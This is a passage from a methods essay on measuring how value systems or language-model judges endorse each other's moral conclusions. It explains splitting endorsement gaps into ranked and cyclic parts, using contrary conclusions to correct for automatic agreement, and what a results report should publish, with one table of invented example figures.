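- C: (−0.2 − 0.4)/3 = −0.2

Differences between these positions make up the ranked part of the gaps, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

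| | A to B | B to C | C to A | Sum around the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the second matrix | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ranked part | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Cyclic part | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.36, with 0.24 from the ranked part and 0.12 from the cyclic part. By this measure, a third of the asymmetry is cyclic.

Random error could produce the same cyclic share. On average, pure noise is one-third cyclic with three value systems and four-fifths cyclic with ten, because larger groups contain many more loops. The size of the loop sum is better evidence than the share. If each score in the second matrix rests on 100 independent verdicts, the sum of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.11, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With ten value systems there are 120 loops of three, and a few will look large by luck, so a researcher shouldn't test the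 largest one as if it were the only one.

Some cycles are real, and Jiang and colleagues stress that they may be inherent in the data, particularly when people judge by several criteria. Suppose A cares most about animals, and B's conclusions are kinder to animals than C's; B cares most about families, and C's conclusions are better for families than A's; and C cares most about personal freedom, and A's conclusions leave people freer than B's. We would then expect the second matrix.

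If some pairs never judge each other, every loop of three can sum to zero even though a longer loop does not. A complete matrix rules this out, which is another reason to collect all the scores.

Each position on the ranked part's scale equals a value system's leniency minus its acceptability, so the gaps alone can't separate the two, and the ranked part is not a measure of bias. Suppose all three models were equally lenient, but A's conclusions were 0.2 harder than average to accept and C's were 0.2 easier. The gaps would be the same as in the first matrix, but subtracting leniency would change nothing, because the asymmetry would reflect what A and C had concluded. That asymmetry might still be uninteresting, since an author can become widely acceptable by claiming very little.

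### When leniency is a value

The main objection to subtracting leniency is that it may be part of the endorser's ethic. A pluralist who believes there are many good ways to live will, on reflection, endorse more of everybody's conclusions than a puritan will. The permissive food code T, for example, was more accepting than the strict code S because of its content. Subtracting leniency would make the pluralist and the puritan look equally open to each other, removing one of the most important differences between them. Back and Kenny's interpretation supports the objection, since they say that variation in leniency shows that people use "different standards" in evaluating others.

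The objection to subtracting the row average is right, because a high average shows that an endorser says yes often but not why. Contrary conclusions can help separate tolerance from automatic agreement. Suppose the conclusion is "it is permissible for this household to eat meat on Sundays", and the contrary is "it is not permissible for this household to eat meat on Sundays". The pluralist accepts the first and rejects the second, while a judge that agrees with whatever it reads accepts both. The researcher can therefore use the contraries to estimate automatic agreement and subtract only that, leaving the rest of the leniency in the score.

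The first matrix shows how much depends on this. Its three models endorse 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 of other models' conclusions, and those figures are compatible with two very different sets of answers to the contraries:

| Endorser | Accepts conclusions | Accepts contraries, if habit explains the leniency | Corrected score | Accepts contraries, if values explain it | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
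| **A** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **B** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **C** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

In the first case, A accepts 0.7 of the claims whichever side they take. By the formula for contrary conclusions, 40% of its verdicts are automatic agreement, so its corrected score is (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6, or 0.5. C's two acceptance rates add up to only 0.6, so 40% of its verdicts are automatic refusals and its corrected score is 0.3/0.6, also 0.5. The asymmetry disappears, as it did when the researcher subtracted leniency. In the second case, each model's two rates add up to 1, so there is nothing to correct. A really is more accepting than C, and subtracting its leniency would have been a mistake.

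Contraries also reveal habits that all the judges share, which the social relations model can't detect because it measures leniency relative to the group. If every judge in the first matrix agreed automatically 30% of the time, real scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would become 0.79, 0.65 and 0.51. The mean would rise from 0.5 to 0.65, but the leniencies of A and C would shrink from +0.2 and −0.2 to +0.14 and −0.14. The judges would therefore look more alike, and none would look unusually agreeable. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their panels, whose average includes any bias that all the judges share.

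This reply depends on choosing contraries that really contradict the conclusions, since a pluralist can sincerely accept two different ways of running a household. Offering "I don't know" as an answer also helps by separating undecided judges from those that refuse automatically.

A researcher can reasonably exclude a relativist's acceptance of both sides from the endorsement score and report the relativism separately. A relativist might object that this correction removes a sincere belief, since they think every moral claim is right for whoever makes it. But their yes then depends entirely on someone having made the claim, and endorsement is supposed to depend on the conclusion and the reasons for it.

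The pair terms remain useful even when leniency is a value. To judge whether A could live under B's conclusions, we need A's full endorsement score, including its leniency. But that score would also be high if A endorsed everyone equally, so we need the pair term to judge whether A has a special affinity with B.

### What to publish

A report of the results should give the full prompt (including the grade of acceptance) and the rule for abstentions, and explain how the researcher chose the conclusions. It should also describe what reflection the judge was allowed, including which reasons it saw, how much it could write before answering, and whether it could compare related cases. If the judge is a language model, the report should give its exact version and settings.

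The main results should include both directions and the diagonal. To summarise them, the researcher can also report the leniencies, acceptabilities and pair terms, and the share of the asymmetry that is cyclic.

Each figure needs a margin of error based on the number of different conclusions, not the number of verdicts, because three verdicts on each of 100 conclusions are still evidence about only 100 conclusions. One method is the bootstrap. A computer draws a new list of conclusions at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole matrix. It does this perhaps a thousand times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. Margalit and colleagues did this with their questions, keeping all the ratings of a question together. They warn that their intervals may still be too narrow because some questions were near-duplicates, so a researcher with several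 conclusions about lambs should draw them as a group.

Finally, the results should appear with and without the correction for automatic agreement. An entry for two models, with invented results from 100 conclusions and 100 contraries in each direction, might look like this (95% intervals in brackets):

| | As measured | Automatic agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E(A→B) | 0.70 (0.61 to 0.79) | 0.10 | 0.67 (0.57 to 0.76) |
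| E(B→A) | 0.50 (0.40 to 0.60) | 0.02 | 0.49 (0.39 to 0.59) |
| Gap | 0.20 (0.07 to 0.33) | | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.32) |

Here the gap barely changes, so A's greater acceptance doesn't come mainly from a habit of agreeing. If the correction had removed or reversed the gap, the conclusion would depend on how well the contraries were written, and readers would need to see them.
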